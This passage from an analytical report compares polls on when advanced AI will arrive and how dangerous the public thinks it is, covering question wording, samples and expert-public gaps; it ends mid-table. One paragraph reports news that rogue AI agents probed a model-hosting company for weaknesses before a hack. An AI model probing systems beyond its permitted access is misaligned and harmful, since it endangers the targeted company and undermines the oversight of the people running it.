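The format of a question affects how many people say "never". In a separate survey of 1,169 Americans in April and May 2023, Anthis and colleagues also asked about sentient AI, which can have experiences such as happiness and suffering. When they asked how many years away it was, 20% said that it already existed and 10% said it never would. When they asked the same people whether AI could ever be sentient, with "not sure" as an option, 38% were not sure and 24% said never. Asking how many years away something is implies that it will happen, so some people apparently give a date for an event they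 doubt.

### Sweden, where most people said "never"

For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to take part in a survey. They posted a paper questionnaire to those who had not answered online after several reminders. Between June and October 2024, 1,026 people answered, a response rate of 25.4%. Random selection is an advantage over online panels that people volunteer to join, but people interested in AI may still have been more willing to answer.

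Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six developments. Those who said yes then chose one of six periods for when it would happen, from less than a year to more than 20 years. The table groups these periods and shows percentages of everyone who answered.

| Development | Will happen | Within 10 years | In 11 to 20 years | In more than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6 | 57.3 | 21.2 | 4.1 |
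| Major increase in unemployment | 40.9 | 27.8 | 11.0 | 2.1 |
| Major improvement in living standards | 40.3 | 20.2 | 16.4 | 3.7 |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 38.7 | 27.8 | 9.5 | 1.4 |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9 | 9.5 | 13.7 | 10.8 |
| Computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as humans | 28.4 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 5.4 |

Among the Swedish respondents who expected AGI (Fors Connolly and colleagues' name for the last row), 46% chose a date within ten years and only 19% chose more than 20 years. These figures don't support the researchers' statement that respondents projected AGI beyond 20 years. The median in this group was 11 to 15 years, which would have been the headline Swedish result if the researchers had left out the "never" answers, as the AIMS survey did. That is still much later than the American medians of two and five years.

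The phrase "all types of jobs" is a high standard because it covers plumbing and nursing as well as office work. It resembles the "every occupation" wording, for which AI researchers gave very late forecasts. Fors Connolly and colleagues suggest that their wording may have made respondents more sceptical.

Among Swedes who gave dates, those who expected one development early tended to expect the others early too. The correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.70, and the strongest was between the dates for machines that do all jobs and for uncontrollable superintelligence. Respondents may have applied a general sense of how fast AI was moving to every question, or they may just have ticked similar boxes down the page. Neither education nor gender was related to the dates. Older people tended to expect unemployment and superintelligence sooner, and people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly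 tended to expect superintelligence later, but these relationships were weak.

### Why more Swedes expected superintelligence than human-level AI

More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence (33.9%) than expected machines that could do every job as well as a human (28.4%). If superintelligence means outperforming people at nearly everything, the second group should be larger. At least about 50 respondents must have expected superintelligence but not human-level machines, and possibly many more did.

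Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. About 318 people said yes to superintelligence and 266 to human-level machines. Only people who answered the two questions differently can create a gap, and there were at most 584 of them, if nobody said yes to both. Even in that case, chance would produce a gap of more than about 47 people only one time in 20, and the actual gap was about 51. Any overlap between the groups would make chance even less likely.

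Some of these answers may be consistent. A program with no body could outwit every government and escape human control without being able to do physical jobs such as cutting hair. A respondent who pictured superintelligence this way could say yes to it and no to robots that do every job. The Swedish questions did not define superintelligence, so the results don't show how many people reasoned like this.

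People may also judge the two statements in different ways. They can reject "all types of jobs" by thinking of just one job that a machine could not do, perhaps a priest's or a midwife's, but they can accept uncontrollable superintelligence by imagining just one way it could happen, and films show many. AI researchers may be doing the same when they forecast a later date for "every occupation" than for "every task". On this view, people judge each scenario by whatever it brings to mind, rather than by working out what a theory of AI progress implies.

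Another possibility is that the question about superintelligence partly measures how people feel about AI. The Swedish data give some support to this. Fors Connolly and colleagues applied latent class analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers, to five of the six questions. They left out the question about human-level machines because that development is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. The analysis found three groups.

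The largest group, 47% of respondents, was optimistic. Almost all of them expected medical breakthroughs and 60% expected better living standards, while only 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. The second group, 42%, was ambivalent. Four in five expected medical breakthroughs, but about 70% expected mass unemployment, 69% expected a deterioration of democracy and 65% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. The remaining 11% were sceptics who expected few benefits or harms. Only a third of them expected medical breakthroughs, and none expected better living standards.

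The ambivalent group therefore contains about four fifths of the people who expected uncontrollable superintelligence (0.42 × 65% is about 27 of the 33.9 points). These people expected most of the bad outcomes on the list, including ones that do not require very advanced AI. Many of them may have chosen "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control" because they expected AI to do harm in general, not because they expected it to become that capable. Others may have thought hard about very capable AI and concluded that it would threaten jobs, elections and human control all at once.

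The three groups are a convenient summary rather than separate camps. One statistical criterion favoured three groups and another favoured four, and the researchers chose three partly because they were easier to interpret. Education was the strongest predictor of membership. Compared with less educated people, those with some education beyond secondary school had 2.56 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, and 1.69 times the odds of being optimists rather than ambivalent. The first figure means that if there were three optimists for every sceptic among less educated people, there would be nearly eight for every sceptic among the more educated.

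People who said they knew a lot about AI had 2.78 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, but their odds of being optimistic rather than ambivalent were not clearly higher. Men had 1.49 times women's odds of being ambivalent rather than optimistic, which contradicts earlier research that found men more hopeful about AI. Age made no clear difference overall.

Carelessness could also produce odd answers. In GovAI's *Appendix C*, Zhang and Dafoe found that people who missed obvious examples, such as industrial robots for robotics, also tended to show signs of inattention, measured by how long they took over the survey. But careless answering probably does not explain the Swedish result, because people who tick "will" or "will not" at random push both percentages towards 50, which narrows the gap between them.

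### Polls from 2025 and 2026

Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, the polling company Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. According to its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the company selected respondents at random and reached them by text message and through an online panel. Respondents read that expert-level AI would pursue complex goals by itself and perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and that superhuman AI would greatly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

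The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that 49% of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. These figures may include people who thought the technology had already arrived, because the first answer on the list was "already exists".

The poll's descriptions probably led respondents to give earlier dates. Respondents read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were actively working on expert-level AI, and that many AI researchers thought superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks. Most expected a longer gap between the two, but naming companies already working on the technology makes it hard to answer "never", and very few people did. In another question in the same poll, 15% said technical limits or government would prevent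 expert-level AI, and 23% said the same of superhuman AI.

These Americans also gave their answers in the logical order, with about 75% expecting expert-level AI to be developed and 67% expecting superhuman AI. In the descriptions they had read, superhuman AI came after expert-level AI. The Swedes might have answered in the same order if they had read similar descriptions.

Americans seem to expect advanced AI later when it is described to them in less detail. The research company Public First found that 55% of Americans expected AI to reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, nearly unchanged from 56% a year earlier. It also found that 44% said they had not known that leading AI companies were trying to build superintelligence.

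Some people think AI is already as clever as a human. In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 American adults, a quota-based sample from its panel of volunteers, to compare AI's ability to think with that of the average person. A third said AI was better and 25% said it was about the same, so 58% considered it at least as good, while 29% said it was worse. They rated it highest on factual questions, where 44% thought it better than people and 18% worse, and lowest on creativity, where 25% thought it better and 37% worse.

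About six weeks earlier, YouGov (2026) and *The Economist* asked Americans to compare AI with "humans" at thinking and reasoning. Among adults under 45, 48% said AI was as good or better, compared with 31% of older adults. The overall figure must therefore have been below 48%, at least ten points lower than in July. Opinion may have changed in six weeks, and each poll has a margin of error of several points, but the difference in wording probably matters more. "The average person" is a lower standard than "humans", which may bring scientists and novelists to mind.

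Neither question measures belief in AGI. Someone can think that a chatbot reasons better than their neighbour and still doubt that it could run a business. People can also use such terms loosely. In an older YouGov poll, 21% of Britons believed robots had already overtaken human intelligence, 38% expected them to do so in time and 20% thought they never would. In the same research, 22% counted machines such as self-checkouts and cash dispensers as robots, and 49% counted voice assistants such as Alexa.

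Americans surveyed in July 2026 by YouGov and the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy thought that robots would start taking people's jobs within five years, but not their own jobs (Capelouto, 2026, *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs*).

### Why the results clash

The polls that asked about dates or probabilities differ in almost every respect.

| Poll | Sample | Milestone | Form of answer | Result |
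|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2018 | 2,000 Americans, weighted | Better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks | Probability by fixed dates | 54% by 2028, 88% by 2068 |
| Anthis and colleagues, 2023 | 1,099 Americans, quotas | AGI, with no definition | Number of years, "already" or "never" | Median two years, without "never" |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, 2024 | 1,026 Swedes, random | All types of jobs as well as humans | Yes or no, then a period | 72% never, 13% within ten years |
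| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | 2,000 Americans, described as random | As good as skilled experts at a wide range of tasks | Choice of periods, including "already", "never" and "not sure" | 49% within two years |

A yes-or-no question and a question about probability can give opposite impressions of the same beliefs. If every Swede thought human-level machines were 40% likely, they should all answer that AI "will not" lead to such machines, and the researchers would report that nobody expected them. A pollster who asked the same people for a probability would report an average of 40%, which suggests that they take the idea seriously. The Swedish questionnaire also had no "don't know" option, so uncertain people had to choose a side or skip the question, and about 9% skipped it.

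This cannot explain the whole gap between Sweden and the United States. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, half of respondents put the chance at 88% or more by 2068, and people that confident would surely have answered "will" to a yes-or-no question. Some of the gap must come from differences in the definition, the country or the people who replied.

The definition probably explains much of it. Bryson Gillette's examples of expert-level AI were tasks such as diagnosing illness, drafting contracts and writing software, none of which requires a robot that can do physical work. AI can already do some of these tasks, so respondents could imagine a somewhat better version of what they had seen. But a precise milestone can seem further away than a vague one. In 2026, members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median date of 2037 for AI that reliably completes eight-hour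 software tasks, a much narrower achievement than AGI.

Also, when people type in a number of years, those with only a rough idea are likely to say five or ten, so answers cluster at those values. The AIMS medians for human-level AI, superintelligence and sentient AI were all exactly five years, although these are very different things. A median at one of these round numbers can stay the same despite large changes in opinion. If 30% of people answer less than five years, 40% exactly five and 30% more than five, nearly a fifth of the sample could switch from an early date to a late one without moving the median. In other cases, a small change in opinion can move the median from five years to ten.

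The polls also differ in who answers them. Online panels consist of volunteers who are comfortable with computers, while the Swedish researchers sent paper forms to people who had not answered online. This may be one reason the Swedes were more sceptical, although nobody has tested it by asking both kinds of sample the same question.

Age differences also vary between polls, so a finding that younger or older people expect advanced AI sooner may not hold in other polls. In the British poll, 26% of people over 55 thought that robots would never match human intelligence, compared with 12% of those aged 18 to 24. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 79% of Americans aged 55 and over thought that expert-level AI would be developed, compared with 72% of younger adults.

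## Polls on how dangerous AI is

Poll results on the danger of AI vary as much as those on when advanced AI will arrive. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned in September 2026 that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When YouGov (2025) asked Americans in August 2025 to choose up to three events most likely to cause human extinction, 16% chose robots or AI. Americans became somewhat more negative about AI between the two polls, but most of the difference is probably because the polls asked different questions.

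### Three polls from September 2026

Quinnipiac conducts its polls by calling randomly chosen landline and mobile numbers. In September, 38% of respondents said they were very concerned about AI's threat to human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned, 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. When asked about everyday life, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good, and 34% expected more good than harm.

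Quinnipiac also asked whether respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about harm by autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Misuse was the greater worry for 52% and autonomous agents for 33%, while 12% had no opinion. Because respondents had to pick one danger, the share of Americans who worry about AI acting by itself may be higher than 33%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. CBS News also found optimism about scientific advances, though pessimism outweighed it. For an earlier AI poll, in May, CBS News (2026) used a YouGov sample of 2,064 adults, weighted to match the population on sex, age, race, education and 2024 vote.

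A Politico poll asked people how large the risk is rather than how concerned they are. Public First ran it online with 2,064 American adults between 13 and 15 September. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none, which leaves about 15% who gave another answer or didn't answer. The first three groups add up to 63%, which both articles rounded up to two thirds.

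### Repeated questions since 2021

These results can't show whether Americans have become more worried, because that requires asking similar samples the same question more than once. Long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare, according to Our World in Data, but three pollsters have asked Americans a relevant question at least three times. The table shows the percentage who gave the more worried answers.

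| Date | Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | – | – |
| December 2022 | 38 | – | – |
| April 2023 | – | 46 | – |
| August 2023 | 52 | – | – |
| November 2023 | – | 43 | – |
| August 2024 | 51 | – | – |
| December 2024 | – | 36 | – |
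| March 2025 | – | 37 | – |
| April 2025 | – | – | 44 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 43 | – |
| March 2026 | – | – | 55 |
| April 2026 | – | 45 | – |
| June 2026 | 52 | – | – |
| September 2026 | – | – | 53 |

Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest series. It asks a representative panel of adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who are more concerned rose from 38% to 52% between two surveys with identical wording, the first of them in the weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and has since stayed within two points of 50%. The share who are more excited has fallen from 18% in 2021 to 9%. The 2021 question began with a short description of AI programs, which Pew later dropped, but this probably did not matter much because the 2021 and 2022 results are almost the same.

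The total has stayed stable because changes in two age groups nearly cancel out. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. Figures for each age group are less exact than the total because they come from fewer people, but both changes continued in 2025 and 2026.

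YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth", using samples drawn from a panel of volunteers and weighted to match the population. In April 2023, 19% of the 20,810 adults polled were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned (YouGov, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). In November, the figures were 18% and 25% among 1,989 adults. The combined share fell to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs. It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June (YouGov, 2025), and 45% around the start of April 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

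The margin of error in the smaller YouGov polls is about 3.8 points, so for a difference between two such polls it is √(3.8² + 3.8²), or about 5.4 points. The nine-point rise between the end of 2024 and spring 2026 is therefore probably real, as far as the formula applies to a panel of volunteers. The two-point rise after June 2025 could easily be chance. Over the three years, concern about extinction fell and then returned to its starting level, even though AI became far more capable, so concern does not simply rise with capability.

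The largest recent change was in answers to Quinnipiac's question about daily life. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, when Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,397 adults for an earlier release of the same title. The share who expected more good fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so much of the rise may have come from people who previously had no view. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%.

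Differences between the questions may explain why pessimism rose by 11 points in Quinnipiac's polls and hardly at all in Pew's. Pew offers a middle answer, which 37% of respondents chose in 2026, and Quinnipiac doesn't. People with mixed feelings can stay in Pew's middle group while their expectations get worse. Pew also records only which feeling is stronger, so a person who goes from slightly worried to terrified gives the same answer both times. Answers to other questions suggest that feelings have become more intense. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Fox News found in December 2025 that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier.

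Two more series of polls show the same trend. Since 2020, Research!America (2026), a group that campaigns for medical research, has asked people to choose between two statements about AI. The share who agreed that AI presents significant risks, such as job loss, loss of privacy or data abuse, rose from about 33% to 49% by 2026, while the share who preferred the statement that AI has tremendous potential to improve life fell from about 52% to 43%. In polls by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly four in ten Americans said in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, compared with 31% in 2025, according to Semafor. Gallup (2026) describes this as a cooling after two years of improving attitudes. Concern about extinction in YouGov's polls similarly fell until late 2024 and then rose.

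### Incidents and warnings in 2026

The September polls followed a run of alarming news. An Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the proposal. In the week of the Politico poll, news outlets reported that rogue OpenAI agents had probed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for weaknesses two months before a major hack. Quinnipiac introduced its results by noting that they followed recent warnings about rogue agents.

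Quinnipiac's question about daily life gave no sign that the September warnings made Americans more pessimistic about AI in general. The share expecting more harm than good was 55% in March and 53% in September. If the two samples were about the same size, the margin of error for the difference is about 4.7 points, so a rise of more than about three points is unlikely. Most of the increase in pessimism that Quinnipiac recorded had happened by March, before the warnings.

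However, people can become more afraid of a catastrophe without expecting AI to do more harm in their own daily lives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18 to 21 September on how serious the risks of AI are. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call them very serious (53% against 29%). The rise in concern that the title describes may be real even though Quinnipiac's figure did not change, since the two pollsters asked about different things.

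There is no good baseline for the September poll answers on human survival. Quinnipiac reported no question on the subject in March, and Politico and CBS News worded their questions differently. We don't know how many Americans would have told Public First in June that the destruction of humanity was almost certain.

Even a perfect baseline would not show that the warnings changed minds. Suppose YouGov had repeated its extinction question at the end of September and found 52%, seven points more than in spring. Concern had been rising by about half a point a month since the end of 2024, so about three of the seven points would be expected from that trend alone. The other four would be within the margin of error for a difference between two polls. A rise too large to be explained by the trend and sampling error could still come from job losses, the midterm election campaign, arguments about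 data centres, or people's own experience with better AI systems. The warnings and the reports of rogue agents also reached the public at nearly the same time, so their effects would be impossible to separate.

Researchers could learn more by interviewing the same people before and after an event, because then a change could not come from a different mix of respondents. If a poll is already under way when news breaks, they could also compare people who answered the day before with people who answered the day after. Both designs make it easier to detect a change, but everyone hears the news, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

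Pollsters also tend to ask about extinction when it is in the news, which can make concern look higher than it usually is. YouGov's highest reading came in spring 2023, when AI was a new and prominent topic, and the figure had fallen ten points by the end of 2024. If the September warnings increased concern, that effect may fade too.

### What "concerned" can mean

Like other concern scales, YouGov's extinction question does not separate how likely people think extinction is from how bad it would be. A person who puts the chance at 1% may reasonably be very concerned, because a 1% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Another may put it at 30% but say they are not very concerned, because they feel they can do nothing about it. A high share of concerned respondents therefore does not show that most people think extinction is likely.

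Many people may also be reporting a general feeling about AI when they answer questions about human survival. In March 2026, 38% of Quinnipiac's respondents were very concerned about AI in general, and in September 38% were very concerned about the threat to human survival. Including those who were somewhat concerned, the totals were 80% in March and 73% in September. If people distinguished sharply between AI's ordinary problems and the end of humanity, the September figures should have been much lower. Opinion could have changed between the two polls, but answers to another question that Quinnipiac repeated suggest that it did not change much.

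Two YouGov polls from spring 2026 produced similarly puzzling results. In one, 41% of people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and in the other, 45% were concerned that AI would. AI is a technology, so the first share should be at least as high as the second. The four-point difference could be chance, but the first question also covers nuclear and biological weapons, so its share should have been much higher. Respondents probably did not think of these weapons when they read "technology".

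Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 45% also seem to measure the same belief, and part of the gap comes from the answers each poll offered. In YouGov's poll, 18% chose "not sure". Quinnipiac's interviewers read out four levels of concern, and only about 2% of people chose none of them. Among people who gave a level of concern, 54% were concerned in YouGov's poll and 74% in Quinnipiac's, so the missing "not sure" option explains about eight of the 28 points.

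Wording probably explains some of the remaining gap between the polls. Quinnipiac asked whether future AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is easier to accept than the claim that AI "will cause the end of the human race". A threat to survival need not end in extinction, and "could potentially" weakens the claim further. People may also express more or less worry to a live interviewer than on a web form, but nobody has tested this with these two questions. The other differences are that one poll used a random sample and the other used volunteers, and that the September warnings came between the two.

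### Words, percentages and odds

Asking how likely extinction is should remove some of this ambiguity. Pollsters for the magazine *The Argument* surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The table lists this with the other American results.

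| Poll | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Random sample, by telephone | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune, September 2026 | 2,064 adults, online | How great is the risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity? | 63% moderate or higher, 37% significant or higher |
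| YouGov, spring 2026 | 1,099 panel volunteers, weighted | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| *The Argument*, in Jain, early summer 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| YouGov, August 2025 | 1,128 panel volunteers, weighted | Which three things are most likely to cause human extinction? | 16% chose AI |

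The questions are paraphrased. The share of respondents who agree falls as the questions become more demanding. Expressing concern is easy, but calling extinction likely requires a prediction, and choosing AI over other dangers means passing over those dangers.

Politico's "almost certain" group is hard to reconcile with the last row. Someone who is almost certain that AI will destroy humanity should list it among the three most likely causes of extinction, and so should many of those who call the risk significant. Together these groups make up 37% of Politico's respondents, more than twice the share who chose AI in 2025. Some of those who call the risk significant may consider nuclear war, climate change and pandemics more likely, and opinion may have shifted in the 13 months between the polls. But some of the 17% who chose "almost certain" probably meant that they strongly dislike where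 AI is going.

Words such as "moderate" and "significant" also don't stand for fixed probabilities. The median AI researcher in the survey by Grace and colleagues put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%. An American who also put the chance at 5% could call it "significant" because so much is at stake, or "very small" because it will probably not happen. Politico's results therefore cannot show whether the public thinks extinction is more likely than researchers do.

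Estimates of existential risk can depend heavily on the format in which people answer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of college graduates, estimates given as percentages were almost a million times higher than those given as odds after people had seen example odds. A millionfold difference is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. The answer format can therefore determine whether a group appears to take the danger very seriously or to consider it negligible.

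The way people handle small numbers probably explains much of this. When asked for a percentage, people tend to give a whole number. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but possible will not enter 0, which would mean it can't happen, so they enter 1 or 2, perhaps without realizing that one chance in a hundred is far more than they meant. With odds, one in a million is as easy to write as one in ten, and the examples give people a sense of how rare an unlikely event is.

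Answers given as odds are not necessarily more accurate, since people tend to stay close to numbers they have just seen. If the examples are all extremely rare events, such as being struck by lightning, respondents may conclude that their answer should be extremely small too, and someone with good reasons to believe in a 10% risk might hesitate to say so. Researchers could check which format works better by asking about dangers whose frequency is known, such as a large asteroid impact, and seeing which answers come closer to the scientific estimate. But a format that works for asteroids might not work for AI, for which no record exists.

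A single percentage for the public's estimate of extinction risk means little. Even comparing two groups' answers to the same question can mislead, because people used to working with probabilities are probably less affected by the question's format than others are.

### Extinction compared with everyday harms

People can say they are very concerned about every item on a concern scale, but their answers still show a clear order of concern. In its spring 2026 poll, YouGov asked each respondent about ten possible results of AI, drawn at random from 15, and asked everyone separately about the end of the human race.

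| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 18% |
| A decline of human oversight in decision-making | 57% | 23% |
| The spread of political propaganda | 56% | 18% |
| The erosion of personal privacy | 54% | 27% |
| The replacement of human jobs | 45% | 31% |
| The creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 28% |
| The reinforcement of societal biases | 37% | 28% |
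| The end of the human race | 18% | 27% |

People worry most about deception and privacy, less about jobs, and by far the least about extinction. Even the reinforcement of biases, which ranked last among the 15 listed harms, had twice as many very concerned respondents as extinction did. The order was the same when YouGov asked about technology in general. It found that 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy and 76% about government surveillance, each about twice the share concerned that technology would end the human race.

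Loss of human oversight ranks surprisingly high, since people should underrate such a slow harm if they judge dangers by how easily examples come to mind. One explanation is that YouGov named the danger, so respondents did not have to think of it themselves. Another is that they were thinking of familiar decisions, such as a computer rejecting a job application. In either case, many Americans who do not expect AI to exterminate humanity still worry about people losing control over decisions.

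When people have to choose among possible causes of extinction, AI also ranks low. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 22% an asteroid or meteor, compared with 16% for AI and 15% for an extreme volcanic eruption or tsunami. In April 2023, YouGov instead asked Americans how concerned they were about possible causes, and at least four worried more people than AI did. Both methods place AI behind at least four other causes, but they give very different shares for AI itself.

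A person might rank AI as only the fourth most likely cause of extinction and still think it quite likely to cause it. But the ranking does show that existential risk is not most Americans' main worry about AI. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important political issues.

Jobs rank in the middle of these lists, and more people see a threat to jobs in general than to their own. In March 2026, 70% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University Poll thought AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of those with jobs were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete, up from 21% in April 2025. Similarly, 46% of respondents to YouGov's spring poll expected AI to have a negative effect on society, and 28% expected a negative effect on their own lives. The research on optimism about personal risks would predict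 this gap, but some of these respondents may be right to feel safer than average.

Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders quote a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota whose main concern about AI is job losses, including his own, and who imagines self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. They also describe the risk of AI escaping human control as an increasingly pressing concern. Because respondents rated both issues so highly, only a question that made them choose between the two could show which matters more to them.

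### Britain and Sweden

Most of these results are American, but British polls show some of the same patterns. YouGov has regularly asked Britons what they consider the top threats to human survival. YouGov (2023) reports that the share who named AI rose by ten points in 2023, after six years of tracking. That year, ChatGPT became widely known, and senior figures in AI signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

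Pew's measure of American concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023. Concern rose in both the United States and Britain within about a year, despite their different governments and news, so the cause was probably something both countries experienced, possibly the chatbots, the warnings, or both. The American and British polls asked different questions, so the rises of 14 and 10 points don't show that Americans reacted more strongly.

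People in the UK and the US seem to have almost identical views on how AI will affect jobs. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found in May 2026 that six in ten people in the UK thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created. In August 2025, 62% of YouGov's American respondents said the same, and 7% expected the opposite. Seven in ten people in the UK were worried about AI's economic effects, half thought these would be worse than a normal recession, and one in five expected civil unrest.

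Fors Connolly and colleagues found that 41% of Swedish respondents expected AI to cause a major increase in unemployment. The Swedes seem calmer than the British and Americans, but their question set a higher standard, since AI can eliminate jobs without raising unemployment so much. About a third of the Swedes expected superintelligent machines that humans could not control, compared with the 27% of American voters who thought extinction likely, but losing control is a weaker claim because people could survive it.

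Translation makes it harder to compare countries. "Concerned" in English can mean anything from mildly interested to frightened, and the nearest word in another language may be stronger or weaker. A ten-point difference between countries may therefore come partly from translation. Changes over time are safer to compare than levels, because each translation keeps the same wording from one poll to the next.

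## The same questions put to experts and the public

Separate polls cannot show how far public opinion is from expert opinion, because wording alone can shift answers by tens of percentage points. Since 2024, four research teams have avoided this problem by asking people who work on AI and people who don't the same questions. All four found that the public expects less benefit from AI than experts do. But each team chose its experts differently, and the experts in one study can be much more pessimistic than those in another.

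### Good or bad for the country

The largest comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. In 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults from its representative panel and 1,013 AI experts, all of them authors of AI publications living in the United States. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years and 15% expected a negative one. Among the public, 17% expected a positive effect and 35% a negative one. The rest expected good and bad equally or weren't sure. More of the public was unsure (16% against 6%), but excluding unsure respondents hardly changes the gap in positive expectations, which becomes 60% of experts against 20% of the public.

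| Over the next 20 years | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 74% | 17% |
| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| Positive effect on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| Positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| Positive effect on school education | 61% | 24% |
| Positive effect on the news people get | 18% | 10% |
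| Positive effect on elections | 11% | 9% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |

The two groups disagree most about work and money and hardly at all about elections and news. More experts (61%) than members of the public (50%) expected AI to harm elections. One possible reason for the agreement is that AI can already make false images and articles, whereas better medicine and higher productivity depend on future progress, which experts find easier to imagine. AI researchers also rank these dangers as the public does. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest figure for any of 11 scenarios. Deepfakes also came first among the harms that worried YouGov's American respondents.

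The public was more likely than experts to expect AI to reduce the total number of jobs (64% against 39%). Only 5% of the public expected more jobs, compared with 19% of experts, and a third of experts expected no great change. But experts were about as likely as the public to expect fewer cashiers (73% of each group) and fewer journalists (about 60% of each), and more likely to expect fewer truck drivers (62% against 33%) and fewer lawyers (38% against 23%). Many experts apparently think that new work will make up for the jobs lost to AI in particular occupations.

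Some of the gap between experts and the public arises because most of the experts were men. Among Pew's experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, which implies that about three quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, the overall share expecting a positive effect would have been about 50% instead of 56%, and the gap with the public would have fallen from 39 points to about 33. Rowe and Wright criticised older studies of risk for ignoring this kind of difference. Here it accounts for only a small part of the gap, since even female experts were more hopeful than men in the general public, 22% of whom expected a positive effect.

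The two groups may also picture different things when they hear "AI". Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, said in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that nearly 80% of the experts thought Americans interact with AI several times a day or almost constantly, while 27% of Americans said they did. An expert who counts spam filters, maps and film recommendations as AI has more examples in mind, and less worrying ones, than someone who thinks of chatbots and film robots.

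The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and the British computer scientists Loakman and Lin have since asked similar questions about AI's overall effect. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 76 practitioners (academics and industry staff who work on AI) and 212 members of the public.

| Study | Question | Experts expecting a good effect | Public expecting a good effect | Gap |
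|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2024 | Effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% | 39 points |
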